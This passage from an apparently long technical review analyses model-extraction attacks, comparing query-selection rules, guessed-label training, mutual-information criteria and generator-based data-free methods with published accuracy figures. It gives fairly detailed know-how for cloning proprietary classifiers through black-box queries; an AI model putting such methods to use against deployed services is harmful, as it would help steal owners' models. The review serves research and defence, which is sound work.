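The attack that chose queries at random apparently had no pretraining, so the large gains in the table combine the benefit of a better starting network with that of better queries. That baseline was also weak. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 queries, it reached 35.4% agreement, while the best pretraining method reached 71.8%. Jagielski and colleagues had reached 74.0% with 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries and ordinary supervised training. The victims and clones differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but the gain over a stronger baseline would probably have been much smaller.

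Pretraining also helped when the pool did not exactly match the victim's data. Zhao and colleagues trained a victim on ten classes from the STL-10 image collection and gave the attacker the collection's 100,000 unlabelled images, which they describe as out-of-distribution. With 4,000 queries, agreement was 41.3% for random choice and 81.9% for the best pretraining method. The mismatch was probably mild, though, because both sets of images come from the same collection.

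### Clustering the pool before the first query

*On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (Podhajski, Dubiński et al., 2025) measures the two benefits of a representation separately. A graph neural network makes predictions from items, called nodes, and the links between them. For example, it might assign a scientific paper to a field using the paper's words and citations. Each of the attacker's queries covers one node.

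Their attack has four steps:

1. An encoder, the part of the network that produces representations, turns every node in the attacker's graph into a list of numbers. Building it takes no queries.
2. An algorithm called K-means sorts the nodes into as many clusters as the attacker has queries.
3. The attacker queries the node closest to the centre of each cluster.
4. They train a small classifier on the answers and leave the encoder unchanged.

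For three citation graphs, Podhajski and colleagues trained the encoder by self-supervised learning and allowed only ten queries. The table gives the accuracy of one type of clone, averaged over three runs.

| Graph | Victim | No pretraining, random queries | Self-supervised encoder, random queries | Self-supervised encoder, clustered queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.3% | 39.1% | 52.7% | 57.7% |
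| Citeseer | 72.1% | 37.8% | 63.3% | 65.6% |
| Pubmed | 80.0% | 57.1% | 69.1% | 69.9% |

The self-supervised encoder added 12 to 26 points, and the choice of queries added 1 to 5. Results on Pubmed varied by several points between runs, so the gain from clustering there could easily be due to chance.

On five other graphs, they allowed 100 queries and used an encoder with random, untrained weights instead of self-supervised learning. This can work for graphs because even an untrained encoder combines each node's features with those of its neighbours, so nodes in similar surroundings end up with similar representations. Choosing queries by clustering these representations beat choosing them at random by 1.8 to 5.6 points of accuracy.

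Podhajski and colleagues also compared clustering with the ranking rules that ActiveThief and other attacks use. These are the accuracies on two of the five graphs, with 100 queries:

| Rule | Physics | Computer science |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 91.2% | 78.4% |
| Random | 86.0% | 74.2% |
| Margin | 82.7% | 75.4% |
| k-centre | 77.3% | 54.5% |
| Entropy | 56.4% | 57.9% |

Choosing by entropy worked very badly, probably because a clone trained on so few labels gives unreliable probabilities. The poor result for k-centre is more surprising, since it often did well in ActiveThief. But k-centre tends to pick outliers. An attacker with 10,000 queries can use some on outliers, but with only 100 it is probably better to query a typical member of each group.

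These experiments drew the attacker's nodes and the victim's training nodes from the same dataset. Podhajski and colleagues tested one kind of mismatch by damaging the Physics graph. Changing half of the node features lowered the clone's accuracy by only 1.5 points, and removing every link lowered it by about 13. But a damaged graph still involves the same task. If someone copying a bird classifier sorted general photographs into 100 clusters and queried one from each, perhaps two of the queries would show birds, and the other 98 would show things like kitchens and cars.

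### Guessing the missing labels

Suppose the attacker has spent the budget and now wants to use the rest of the pool. In the best-known attack of this kind, Jagielski and colleagues used a semi-supervised method called MixMatch, which trains the clone on its own guesses:

1. For each unqueried image, average the clone's predictions over a few randomly altered copies.
2. Sharpen the average. With a temperature of 0.5, this means squaring each probability and rescaling, so 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. The result is the guessed label.
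3. Blend random pairs of images, and blend their labels in the same proportions.
4. Train the clone on the blends, then guess again with the improved clone.

*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) describes the loss as cross-entropy on the labelled examples plus squared error on the unlabelled ones. Squared error limits the effect of a bad guess because it cannot exceed 2 for any two lists of probabilities, whereas cross-entropy has no upper limit.

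Jagielski and colleagues tested MixMatch on victims trained on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. The victims' accuracies were 95.75% and 97.36%. Each cell gives the clone's accuracy, then its agreement with the victim.

| Victim | Training method | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Queried images only | 79.3% / 79.5% | 89.5% / 89.9% | 94.3% / 94.7% |
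| SVHN | MixMatch | 95.8% / 96.4% | 96.9% / 97.5% | 97.1% / 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Queried images only | 53.4% / 53.6% | 73.5% / 74.0% | 86.5% / 87.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | MixMatch | 88.0% / 88.8% | 90.6% / 91.4% | 93.3% / 94.0% |

On both tasks, MixMatch with 250 queries beat ordinary training with 4,000. This is a much larger reduction in queries than any of the ranking rules in ActiveThief produced.

But the attacker's unlabelled images were the victim's own training images with the labels removed. Jagielski and colleagues defend the assumption that the attacker has natural data for the task by arguing that a thief wants the model to label data they already have. A hospital with thousands of its own scans might copy a diagnostic model to avoid paying to have each one diagnosed. That case is reasonable, but it differs from one where the attacker doesn't know the training distribution.

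When the pool comes from the victim's own task, each image belongs to one of the victim's classes, so the clone can often guess the label from similar images that the victim has labelled. Most images in a general pool belong to none of those classes. If an image shows a teapot, for example, the victim would still return an answer, but the clone would have to guess that answer without a true class to guide it. The sixteenfold saving therefore shows how much unlabelled data helps an attacker who has images from the victim's task, but it is weak evidence of how much it would help an attacker without them.

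### A committee of clones

Jindal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Army of Thieves*, used guessed labels with a general pool, the 1.2 million photographs of ImageNet. They trained five clones instead of one. All five started from networks pre-trained on ImageNet, but they had different architectures, and the attacker used the disagreements between them to choose queries. (Some attacks that generate their own inputs also use a committee, to train the generator.)

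They tried two measures of disagreement. The first averages the five clones' probabilities and takes the entropy of the average. The second counts each clone's top answer as a vote and takes the entropy of the vote shares. If three clones vote for cat, one for dog and one for ship, the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the entropy is 1.37 bits. The measures can differ sharply. If all five clones give cat 0.55 and dog 0.45, they all vote for cat and the vote entropy is zero, but the entropy of the average is 0.99 bits.

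The victims returned hard labels and the budget was 30,000 queries. The attacker kept 3,000 for validation and spent the rest over ten rounds, then turned to the unqueried images. The method for these was a version of FixMatch, which guesses a label from a lightly altered image and then trains on a heavily altered copy:

1. Flip each unqueried image, and discard it if more than one clone changes its answer.
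2. Keep the image only if all five clones give the same answer, each with a confidence of at least 0.9.
3. Keep at most 100 images per class.
4. Distort the images heavily and train all five clones to give the guessed labels, while continuing to train on the victim's real answers.

The table shows the committee's accuracy before and after this last stage.

| Victim | Random choice | Entropy of average | With guessed labels | Entropy of votes | With guessed labels |
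|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75.6% | 81.9% | 82.5% | 82.9% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 43.0% | 48.6% | 50.1% | 47.9% | 49.9% |
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 59.0% | 62.8% | 60.8% | 64.8% | 62.6% |
| Birds | 33.8% | 38.8% | 39.3% | 33.3% | 30.8% |

Guessed labels helped in five of eight cases, by at most about two points. On Caltech-256 they made results about two points worse under both measures. The tiny gains on CIFAR-10 are partly due to the limit of 100 guessed images per class, which allows at most 1,000 alongside 27,000 queried ones.

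Jindal and colleagues think the losses come from an imbalance between classes. The clones are most confident about the classes they have seen most often, so most of the guesses fall in those classes. Training on the guesses makes the clones still more confident about them, and they start to get worse at recognising the rest. On the bird victim, the species with the most guessed images were almost always those the victim had assigned most often to the queried images. The limit per class stops one species from dominating the guesses completely, but it can't supply examples of a species that the clones never recognise with confidence.

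The committee's advantage over random choice is also weaker evidence for its query selection than it seems. The random baseline was apparently a single clone with the victim's architecture. The committee member with that architecture, trained on the queries the committee chose, scored from 1.4 points below the baseline to 2.5 points above it. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the committee's other networks. One of them, EfficientNet, reached 87.6% on CIFAR-10 by itself, more than the whole committee.

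### How a confident guess goes wrong

Agreement between clones is weak evidence on out-of-distribution data. Suppose the victim recognises 200 bird species and has labelled many of the attacker's photographs of yellow objects "goldfinch". The pool also contains an unqueried photograph of a lemon. All five clones give goldfinch a probability of 0.95 and yellow warbler 0.03, and flipping the picture doesn't change these predictions, so the photograph passes every test and enters the training set labelled "goldfinch".

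If the attacker had sent the photograph, the victim would have answered "yellow warbler", perhaps because of the texture of the peel. The cross-entropy with the guessed label is −log₂ 0.95, or 0.07 bits, so training appears to be going well. With the victim's answer, it would have been −log₂ 0.03, or 5.06 bits, which would have caused a large correction.

Training on distorted copies of the lemon then strengthens the link between yellow and goldfinch. Before this, the clones might have assigned probabilities of 0.52 to yellow warbler and 0.48 to goldfinch for an image of a real yellow warbler. A small shift is enough to reverse that order, and the clones now misclassify the warbler as a goldfinch.

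The committee offers little protection against wrong guesses, because its members learned from the same victim answers and started from networks trained on the same photographs, so they are likely to share mistakes. The attacker queries the victim on inputs where the clones disagree, so a mistake they all share is the least likely to be found. With a pool of real bird pictures, a unanimous and confident guess would more often be right, because the victim's answers follow a clear pattern on pictures of that kind.

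### Keeping the guesses in check

In *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, Raj, Swaika and colleagues (2025) tested guessed labels with a pool that was relevant to the task but from a different source. Their main victim detected gallbladder cancer in ultrasound images. The attacker had 15,800 frames from a separate public collection of ultrasound videos and could query the victim for hard labels on 5,000 of them.

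Adding plain FixMatch to randomly chosen queries lowered the clone's accuracy from 66.4% to 65.6% and its agreement from 71.3% to 66.4%. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 122 images, so the drop in accuracy amounts to one image and the drop in agreement to six. This is only weak evidence of harm, but the results show none of the large gains that MixMatch produced on CIFAR-10.

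Raj and colleagues' own method, QueryWise, limits how far the clone can drift towards its own mistakes. It first trains an "anchor" model on the victim's answers alone, then freezes it. A new clone learns from those answers and from the soft predictions of two guides, the anchor and a "teacher". The teacher's weights are a slow average of the clone's own, which after each batch become

teacher ← 0.999 × teacher + 0.001 × clone.

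The frozen anchor keeps the guesses close to what it learned from the victim's answers, and the slow average keeps one bad batch from changing the clone too much. Unqueried images are used only if the anchor's confidence in its prediction exceeds 95%. QueryWise also adjusts for classes that are rare among the victim's answers.

With random queries, this raised accuracy on the gallbladder task to 71.3% and agreement to 74.6%. On a second medical task, recognising COVID-19 in lung ultrasound, agreement rose slightly but accuracy fell from 66.0% to 63.9%. Raj and colleagues also tested QueryWise on six standard image datasets. It improved accuracy on all six when combined with k-centre selection, by 1.6 to 13.2 points, and on four when combined with random queries.

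Another way to avoid reinforcing the clone's mistakes is to take the initial labels from a source other than the clone. *StolenLoRA* (Wang, Teng and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker knows the names of the victim's classes and can generate pictures of them with a text-to-image model. A picture generated from a description of a goldfinch starts with the label "goldfinch", without a query. If the clone gives the same label with at least 95% confidence, the attacker accepts it. Otherwise the picture becomes a candidate for querying, and the attacker starts with the candidates the clone is least confident about.

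Wang and colleagues compared this with sending generated pictures at random, using 10,000 queries on each of five tasks. When the clone and victim started from different pre-trained networks, the selective method was more accurate on all five, by 1.4 to 13.3 points. When both started from the same network, it was more accurate on three tasks but less accurate on birds, by 2.1 points, and on flowers, by 6.3. A label taken from the prompt is still a guess at the victim's label, because the picture may not show what the prompt describes, and even if it does, the victim may classify it differently.

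## How can mutual information pick the queries?

Ranking by uncertainty can waste queries on inputs from which the clone learns almost nothing, like the volcano photographs sent to a bird classifier. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, so an attacker can use it to estimate, before sending a query, how much the clone would learn from the answer.

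For two variables X and Y, it is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ],

summed over every pair of values. This equals H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the entropy of X and H(X|Y) is the average entropy that remains once Y is known. It is zero when X and Y are independent.

Papers on extraction use the same formula with quite different things in place of X and Y:

| X and Y | What a high value means |
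|---|---|
| The victim's answer and the clone's parameters | The answer would narrow down which clone is right |
| The clone's predictions and the victim's | Each model's predictions reveal a lot about the other's |
| A surrogate dataset's labels and the victim's answers | The dataset's classes line up with the victim's |
| The pixels of two images | The images are redundant |

### How much an answer narrows down the clone

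Many different clones can fit the answers an attacker has collected. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* computes sets of such clones for tabular, medical-imaging and text tasks. Clones that matched the victim about equally well still varied considerably in other respects, such as how fairly they treated different groups. The answer to a useful query would rule out some of these clones.

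An attacker can't consider every possible setting of a neural network's parameters, but they can train a few clones and treat each as equally likely to be right. The mutual information between the answer and the choice of clone is then the entropy of the clones' average prediction, minus the average of their separate entropies. Here are two clones and two images, with probabilities for cat and dog:

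| Image | Clone 1 | Clone 2 | Entropy of average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| B | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The average prediction is 0.5 and 0.5 for both images, so ranking by its entropy gives them the same score. But the clones disagree on image A, so if the victim answers "cat", clone 1 becomes nine times as likely as clone 2, and the uncertainty about which clone is right falls from 1 bit to 0.47. On image B both clones give "cat" the same probability, so the answer can't favour either clone.

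Army of Thieves didn't test mutual information. Its committee used two simpler measures, and both can mislead. The entropy of the average doesn't distinguish image A from image B, and the entropy of the votes can exaggerate tiny differences. If three clones give cat a probability of 0.51 and two give it 0.49, the vote entropy is 0.97 bits even though the clones practically agree, while the mutual information is almost zero.

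Mutual information has worked well on a related problem. In *All models are wrong, some are useful*, Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues (2024) used it to find the most accurate of several ready-made classifiers with as few labels as possible. Their method repeatedly requests the label expected to reveal most about which classifier is best. Across 16 datasets and more than 1,500 models, it reduced the number of labels needed by up to 94% compared with the strongest alternative. The method must assume an error rate for the best model. If they assumed 10%, each label multiplied the odds of a model that predicted it correctly, relative to one that got it wrong, by nine. This sometimes gave too much weight to a few labels, and assuming a higher error rate worked better.

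Okanovic and colleagues chose examples from the data on which the model would be used. An attacker with an out-of-distribution pool faces a harder problem, because mutual information filters out inputs on which every clone is equally unsure, but not irrelevant inputs on which the clones disagree. For example, two clones of a bird classifier might assign a photo of a volcano to different species.

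Like the other rules that score inputs one at a time, mutual information can fill a batch with near-copies. When Jindal and colleagues added k-centre selection to the entropy of the average, accuracy rose from 62.8% to 68.2% on Caltech-256 and from 38.8% to 45.9% on birds, but it hardly changed on CIFAR-10. The gains may have come from reducing the number of near-copies.

### Matching surrogate labels to the victim's answers

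Surrogate data often has labels of its own, and the attacker can check whether they correspond to anything the victim recognises. Suppose the victim separates cats from dogs, and the attacker sends it 20 pictures with each of four labels:

| Surrogate label | Victim answers "cat" | Victim answers "dog" | Entropy of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 18 | 2 | 0.47 bits |
| Wolf | 2 | 18 | 0.47 bits |
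| Teapot | 10 | 10 | 1 bit |
| Lorry | 10 | 10 | 1 bit |

The victim outputs "cat" 40 times out of 80, so its outputs have 1 bit of entropy overall. The average entropy within a label is 0.73 bits. The mutual information between labels and outputs is therefore 0.27 bits, all of it from the tigers and wolves. With only those two labels, it would be 0.53 bits. The attacker might conclude that animals are worth querying but household objects are not.

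No published attack seems to select queries this way, so the table is only an illustration. The adaptive policy in Knockoff Nets also learns which labels to favour, but from rewards such as the victim's certainty. The closest use of mutual information is in *DRMI* (He, Meng and colleagues, 2021), which chooses images separately within each label of the attacker's dataset. But *DRMI* measures the information shared between images and doesn't use the victim's answers to choose them.

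The idea has two weaknesses. First, if a label predicts the victim's answers well, the attacker can guess those answers without querying the victim. If the victim has answered "cat" for 18 of 20 tigers, it will probably answer "cat" for the next one. Second, the label can miss patterns in the answers. The answers for the teapots are harder to predict, and they could depend on something the label doesn't capture, such as whether the handles resemble ears. The measure is therefore better suited to finding relevant groups of images than to choosing images within a group.

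Estimating mutual information also takes several queries per label. With only one, each label would appear to predict the victim's answer perfectly, even if the victim answered at random. Sending 20 pictures for each of ImageNet's 1,000 labels would take 20,000 queries, which is more than many attacks use in total.

### The objective behind Marich

Karmakar and Basu (2023), in *Marich*, apply mutual information to the two models' predictions. Their "max-information" attack looks for the clone and the query distribution that together maximise the information shared between the clone's predictions and the victim's. Leaving the inputs out of the notation, and writing V and C for the two models' predictions, the quantity to maximise is

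I(V; C) = H(C) − H(C|V).

The attacker can't calculate this for candidate queries, because they don't yet have the victim's answers. Karmakar and Basu argue that H(C|V) is never larger than the cross-entropy loss L between the two models, which gives a lower bound:

I(V; C) ≥ H(C) − E[ L(V(x), C(x; θ)) ].

The entropy term, H(C), favours queries on which the clone's predictions are uncertain. The mismatch term, the average loss, favours a clone that agrees with the victim. Karmakar and Basu also show that the same expression with its sign reversed is an upper bound on the KL divergence between the models. Maximising this expression should therefore make the clone both more informative and closer to the victim.

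The mismatch term is necessary because mutual information doesn't depend on what the classes are called. A clone that answers "dog" whenever the victim answers "cat", and "cat" whenever the victim answers "dog", can share a full bit with the victim without ever agreeing with it. But if the victim answers "cat" to every query, a clone that always predicts "cat" agrees perfectly and shares no information with it.

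However, the bounds don't always hold. The proof for the KL divergence assumes that the clone's predictions have no more entropy than the victim's, but a half-trained clone is often less certain than the victim. Suppose the only query is a picture that the victim is certain shows a cat, and the clone gives cat a probability of 0.9. The loss is 0.15 bits and the clone's entropy is 0.47 bits, so the upper bound on the divergence would be −0.32 bits, even though a divergence can't be negative. The lower bound on mutual information would be 0.32 bits, but the true value is zero because the victim's answer never varies.

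Taken literally, the mismatch term also makes the objective favor inputs on which the clone already matches the victim, which is the wrong preference for choosing queries. Marich instead looks for inputs on which they differ, since training on those should bring the models together. That choice is sensible, but it doesn't follow from the formula. The derivation explains where Marich's components came from, but the case for using them has to rest on the experiments.

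### How Marich chooses a batch

Marich starts by querying a few hundred random inputs from a public pool and training a clone on the hard labels. Then, in each round, it narrows the pool in three steps:

1. Keep the B unqueried inputs on which the clone's prediction has the highest entropy.
2. For each of these, calculate how the entropy would change if each part of the input changed slightly. Sort the inputs into clusters by this pattern, with as many clusters as there are classes, and keep the 80% of inputs closest to the cluster centres.
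3. Find the already queried inputs on which the clone differs most from the victim. Of the inputs left after step 2, keep the 80% that most resemble these.

The attacker queries what remains and trains the clone further. Step 3 has to rely on resemblance because the attacker can't measure the loss on an input without querying the victim with it. It also assumes that similar-looking inputs cause similar mistakes, which is only roughly true for photographs compared by raw pixels.

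When B is 250, the three steps leave 250, 200 and 160 inputs. The entropy step removes most of the inputs, reducing a pool of many thousands to 250, while the diversity and mismatch steps together remove only 90 more.

### What Marich achieved

Karmakar and Basu compared Marich with random choice, k-centre, margin, entropy and least confidence, which picks the inputs whose top class has the lowest probability. The table gives the clone's accuracy, averaged over repeated runs.

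| Victim and its accuracy | Clone | Query pool | Queries | Marich | Best other rule | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, logistic regression, 90.8% | Logistic regression | Handwritten letters | 1,863 | 74.0% | 52.6% | 46.9% |
| Digits, logistic regression, 90.8% | Logistic regression | CIFAR-10 | 959 | 81.1% | 79.1% | 69.2% |
| Digits, simple image network, 94.8% | Simple image network | Handwritten letters | 6,317 | 86.8% | 85.5% | 82.5% |
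| CIFAR-10, deep image network, 91.8% | Simple image network | ImageNet | 8,429 | 56.1% | 42.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-10, deep image network, 91.8% | Pre-trained deep network | ImageNet | 8,429 | 71.7% | 70.7% | 70.5% |
| BBC News, language model, 98.6% | Pre-trained language model | AG News | 474 | 85.5% | 79.3% | 76.3% |

Marich came first in all six experiments, but its advantage over random choice ranged from 1 to 27 points. The two attacks on the CIFAR-10 victim differ only in the clone. Marich beat random choice by 15 points when the clone was a simple network, but by only 1.2 points when it was a pre-trained one, which is less than the 2-point standard deviation of the random results. Switching to the pre-trained network raised the accuracy of random choice by 30 points. An attacker who can download a suitable pre-trained network would gain far more from it than from Marich.

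The news result is also uncertain. With 474 queries, random choice had a standard deviation of almost 17 points, so a few bad runs could account for much of the difference.

The paper's abstract also reports that Marich's clones reach roughly 60–95% of the victim's accuracy, but the upper figure is doubtful. It comes from a logistic regression model copied with CIFAR-10 queries. The text reports 86.8% accuracy for that clone, but the tables report 81.1%. If the tables are right, the best clone reached about 92% of its victim's accuracy.

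Karmakar and Basu put entropy first because it is the fastest step. Choosing 100 inputs from 4,500 took about 2 seconds by entropy, 11 by the diversity step and 42 by the mismatch step. They don't remove one step at a time to see what each contributes. The closest they come is comparing Marich with entropy alone, which Marich beat by between 1.7 and 24.6 points. The largest gap is surprising because nearly two-thirds of the high-entropy inputs survive Marich's other steps. Near-copies among the highest-ranked letters might explain it, but so might a difference in how the clones were trained.

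Karmakar and Basu used membership inference, which means guessing whether a given input was in the training set, to check whether the clones held information about the victim's private data. Guesses made with Marich's clones were right 84–96% of the time. But the inputs from outside the training set came from different datasets. For one digit classifier they were CIFAR-10 photographs, and telling digits from photographs doesn't require knowing which digits the victim was trained on. With the pre-trained clone of the CIFAR-10 victim, the guesses were right 90.4% of the time, while always guessing "in the training set" would have scored 90%.

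### Does the query data resemble the training data too closely?

Dai, Lv and colleagues (2023) object in *MeaeQ* that Marich takes its queries from data related to the victim's training data, although the attacker supposedly doesn't know what that data was. Their example is the pair of news datasets.

The objection is fair for that experiment. BBC News and AG News both consist of news articles sorted by topic, and an attacker would need to know that the victim classifies news before choosing such a pool. Handwritten letters are also close to handwritten digits, and some pairs, such as O and 0 or S and 5, can look nearly identical. ImageNet overlaps with CIFAR-10.

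But resemblance doesn't explain every result. Unrelated photographs from CIFAR-10 produced a better copy of the digit classifier than letters did, with about half as many queries. However, that victim was a logistic regression model, which Tramèr and colleagues had already shown can be extracted with random inputs. The result is therefore only weak evidence that unrelated photographs would work as well against a deep network.

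The objection also matters less for comparing selection rules, because every rule drew on the same pool. A closely related pool probably raised the accuracy of random choice too. No experiment has tested whether Marich would keep its lead in a pool of mostly irrelevant inputs, such as the general text that Pal and colleagues took from Wikipedia. Marich's first step ranks inputs by entropy, the rule most likely to waste queries in such a pool.

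### Removing redundant images

Mutual information can also compare two images without involving either model. For images u and v, let p(i, j) be the share of pixel positions at which u has brightness i and v has brightness j. The ordinary formula, applied to p, then measures how well a pixel's brightness in one image predicts the brightness at the same position in the other.

Take an image of four pixels, 0 0 1 1, where 0 is black and 1 is white:

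| Compared with | Pixels | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Itself | 0 0 1 1 | 1 bit |
| Its negative | 1 1 0 0 | 1 bit |
| The same image moved along by one pixel | 1 0 0 1 | 0 bits |
| A plain black image | 0 0 0 0 | 0 bits |

The measure detects an exact copy of an image but misses a copy shifted by a single pixel. A single-color image shares no information with any other image, so it counts as completely non-redundant even though it would be a poor query.

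DRMI is designed to select the set of images with the smallest total mutual information between pairs. Finding the best set is computationally infeasible for large pools, so He and colleagues build one greedily, adding whichever image shares the least information with those already chosen, and then swap images in and out until the total stops falling. Raising each pair's mutual information to the second or fourth power, which penalises close matches more heavily, improved the results.

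With the victim's own digits as the pool and 150 queries, the clone reached 92.1% accuracy, compared with 85.0% for random choice and 86.6% for images that two volunteers picked by hand to avoid repetition. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 queries, DRMI reached 89.7% and random choice 72.3%. But this random baseline was weak. Jagielski and colleagues had reached 86.5% with ordinary training on the same number of queries, which would reduce the gain from 17 points to about 3.

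Both pools came from the victim's own dataset, where every image is relevant and avoiding repetition is a reasonable goal. He and colleagues also attacked the digit classifier with digits from a different collection, USPS. Querying 600 selected images produced a clone with 93.7% accuracy, compared with 95.6% for querying all 7,291. They didn't report results for a random selection from USPS, so it isn't clear how much DRMI contributed.

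Zhang, An and colleagues (2023), in *SODM*, applied the same measure to generated images. Their victim was an object detector, which draws boxes around the objects in a picture and names them. They first sent it pictures from the internet to find out which objects it recognised. They then had ChatGPT write descriptions of those objects and Stable Diffusion, an image generator, turn them into pictures. They also made altered copies, some with patches erased and some with small changes designed to mislead a detector.

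Filtering by pairwise mutual information reduced the query set from 8,993 images to 8,390, or by 6.7%. The clone's detection score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.716 to 0.689, compared with 0.769 for the victim. Removing 603 images at random was not tested and might have done just as well. In a separate comparison, using 18,626 images instead of 8,993 raised the score by only 0.006, so a loss of 0.027 from removing 603 seems large, although it could be variation between training runs. The published algorithm applies the filter after the victim has labelled the images, so an attacker would have to move it earlier to save any queries.

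Even then, the filter would measure only how much the images repeat each other. An attacker could calculate every value without contacting the victim, and the values would be the same whether the victim detects cars or tumours. Two almost identical images can be very informative if the victim answers them differently, because they show where a decision boundary lies. Zhang and colleagues made their altered copies to find such boundaries, so a filter that removes similar images could easily discard some of the most useful ones.

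## How does a generator find inputs on which clone and victim disagree?

A generator is a network that turns random numbers into an input, such as an image. The attacker sends its images to the victim, measures how far the victim's answers are from the clone's, and adjusts the generator so that the next images produce a larger difference. Training the clone on those images then reduces the difference. The attacker needs no real data for this, but usually needs millions of queries, partly because they can't see inside the victim and must use queries to find out which changes to an image would increase the disagreement.

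### Growing a few real examples into thousands

An earlier method made new inputs by altering real ones. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, wanted images that a victim would misclassify, and needed a clone to design them on. Their victim was a digit classifier that they had trained on MetaMind, an online service that returned only hard labels. Queries made of random noise taught the clone nothing, so they started with a small set of real images and expanded it:

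1. Send the images to the victim and train the clone on the answers.
2. For each image, calculate how the clone's probability for the victim's label would change if each pixel became slightly brighter.
3. Make a new image by shifting every pixel by a fixed step, up if brightening it raises that probability and down if brightening it lowers it.
4. Add the new images to the set and start again.

In symbols, an image x with the victim's label y produces

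x′ = x + λ · sign(∂C_y(x)/∂x),

where C_y is the clone's probability for y and λ is the size of the step. With λ = 0.1, a pixel with a brightness of 0.50 becomes 0.60 or 0.40. The table of slopes for every class and pixel is called the Jacobian, so the method is known as Jacobian-based dataset augmentation.

The set doubles in each round. Papernot and colleagues drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad, and six rounds turned them into 6,400 images. The resulting clone classified 67.0% of test digits correctly, compared with 95.0% for the victim. A clone that started from 150 real test digits reached 81.2%. Both clones were poor digit classifiers but good enough for designing images to mislead the victim, which was fooled by up to 84% of those designed on the better clone.

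Papernot and colleagues suggested altering only a fixed number of randomly chosen images in each later round to slow the doubling. Starting from 100 images, six normal rounds would take 6,400 queries. Limiting the last three rounds to 400 new images each would reduce the total to 2,000. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) uses the same method to copy logistic regression models as well as neural networks.

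Descriptions of the method differ on the direction of the step. The formula above makes the clone more confident in the victim's label, but Kariyappa and colleagues implemented a step that makes the clone less confident by increasing its loss. Papernot and colleagues found that switching between the two directions every few rounds improved the clone.

Either way, the new images stay close to the original ones, which Kariyappa and colleagues blame for the method's poor results on harder tasks. With 100 starting images, their clone of an SVHN house-number classifier reached 17.2% accuracy, while one trained on random noise reached 77.7%. Their traffic-sign clone did even worse, but Papernot and colleagues had reached 71.4% on traffic signs with 1,000 starting images. That dataset has 43 kinds of sign, so 100 images provide only about two of each. The method seems to depend heavily on how many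 real examples the attacker has.

### Two networks with opposite goals

Two similar attacks, MAZE by Kariyappa and colleagues and DFME (data-free model extraction) by Truong and colleagues, removed the need for real examples at about the same time. Both adapted a method for distilling a model whose training data is no longer available. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes generators as still central to data-free extraction.

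The generator G takes a list of random numbers z and produces an image G(z). Write θ for the clone's parameters and φ for the generator's. The attacker looks for

min over θ, max over φ, of E[ L( V(G(z; φ)), C(G(z; φ); θ) ) ],

where L is the disagreement loss between the victim's answer and the clone's, and E averages over random z. The same number appears in both halves of the problem. The attacker changes the clone to make it smaller and the generator to make it larger.

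One round of DFME goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of random z and turn each into an image.
2. Find out from the victim and the clone how the disagreement would change if the images changed, and adjust the generator to increase it.
3. Draw a fresh batch, send the images to the victim, and adjust the clone to match the answers. Do this five times.
4. Repeat from step 1 until the query budget runs out.

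The design resembles a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to make realistic pictures by competing with a second network that tells real pictures from generated ones. A GAN's generator learns to imitate a fixed set of real pictures, but this generator's target changes during training, because an image that exposes a mistake is no longer useful once the clone has corrected it. The formula also doesn't reward the generator for making realistic images.

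### Estimating a slope through a closed model

Adjusting the clone is straightforward because the victim's output for a given image is a fixed list of numbers. The attacker can calculate how each of the clone's parameters affects the distance between the clone's output and that list.

Adjusting the generator is harder. A change to its parameters changes the image x, which changes the victim's answer. By the chain rule,

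∂L/∂φ = ∂L/∂x × ∂x/∂φ.

The attacker owns the generator and can calculate the second factor exactly. The first factor is the rate at which the disagreement changes with each pixel, and part of it depends on the victim's parameters, which the attacker can't see.

Both attacks estimate this factor by forward differences, which means changing the input slightly and measuring what happens. Take an image with a single pixel, and let the disagreement be the difference between the two models' probabilities for "cat":

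| | Brightness 0.500 | Brightness 0.501 |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | 0.700 | 0.703 |
| Clone | 0.600 | 0.601 |
| Disagreement | 0.100 | 0.102 |

The disagreement rises by 0.002 when the brightness rises by 0.001, so the slope is 2, and the generator should make brighter images. Measuring the slope took two queries to the victim.

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so testing each one separately would take 3,073 queries per image. The attacker instead changes all of them at once in a random direction. For m random directions u₁ to u_m, each of length 1, the estimate is

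(1/m) Σᵢ d · [L(x + εuᵢ) − L(x)]/ε · uᵢ,

where d is the number of values in the image and ε is a small step, 0.001 in both papers.

The factor d makes up for the directions that the attacker didn't test. Suppose an image has two pixels, and the true slopes along them are 3 and 1. Testing the direction (1, 0) gives an estimate of (6, 0), and testing (0, 1) gives (0, 2). Each estimate is wrong, but their average is (3, 1), which matches the true slopes.

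DFME uses one random direction per image. In 3,072 dimensions, a random direction is typically about 89 degrees away from the true slope, so it provides very little information about that slope. But the estimate never points the wrong way, because the formula reverses the direction if the disagreement falls along it. When Truong and colleagues tested how much this matters by randomly flipping the estimates half the time, the clone's accuracy on CIFAR-10 never rose above 20%.

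The method also needs precise soft labels. If the victim in the table returned only "cat", it would give the same answer at both brightness levels, and the attacker would learn nothing about its slope. Attacks on hard-label victims therefore have to train the generator differently, for example by using disagreement between two clones.

### Where the millions of queries go

With B images per batch, one generator step and five clone steps, a round costs

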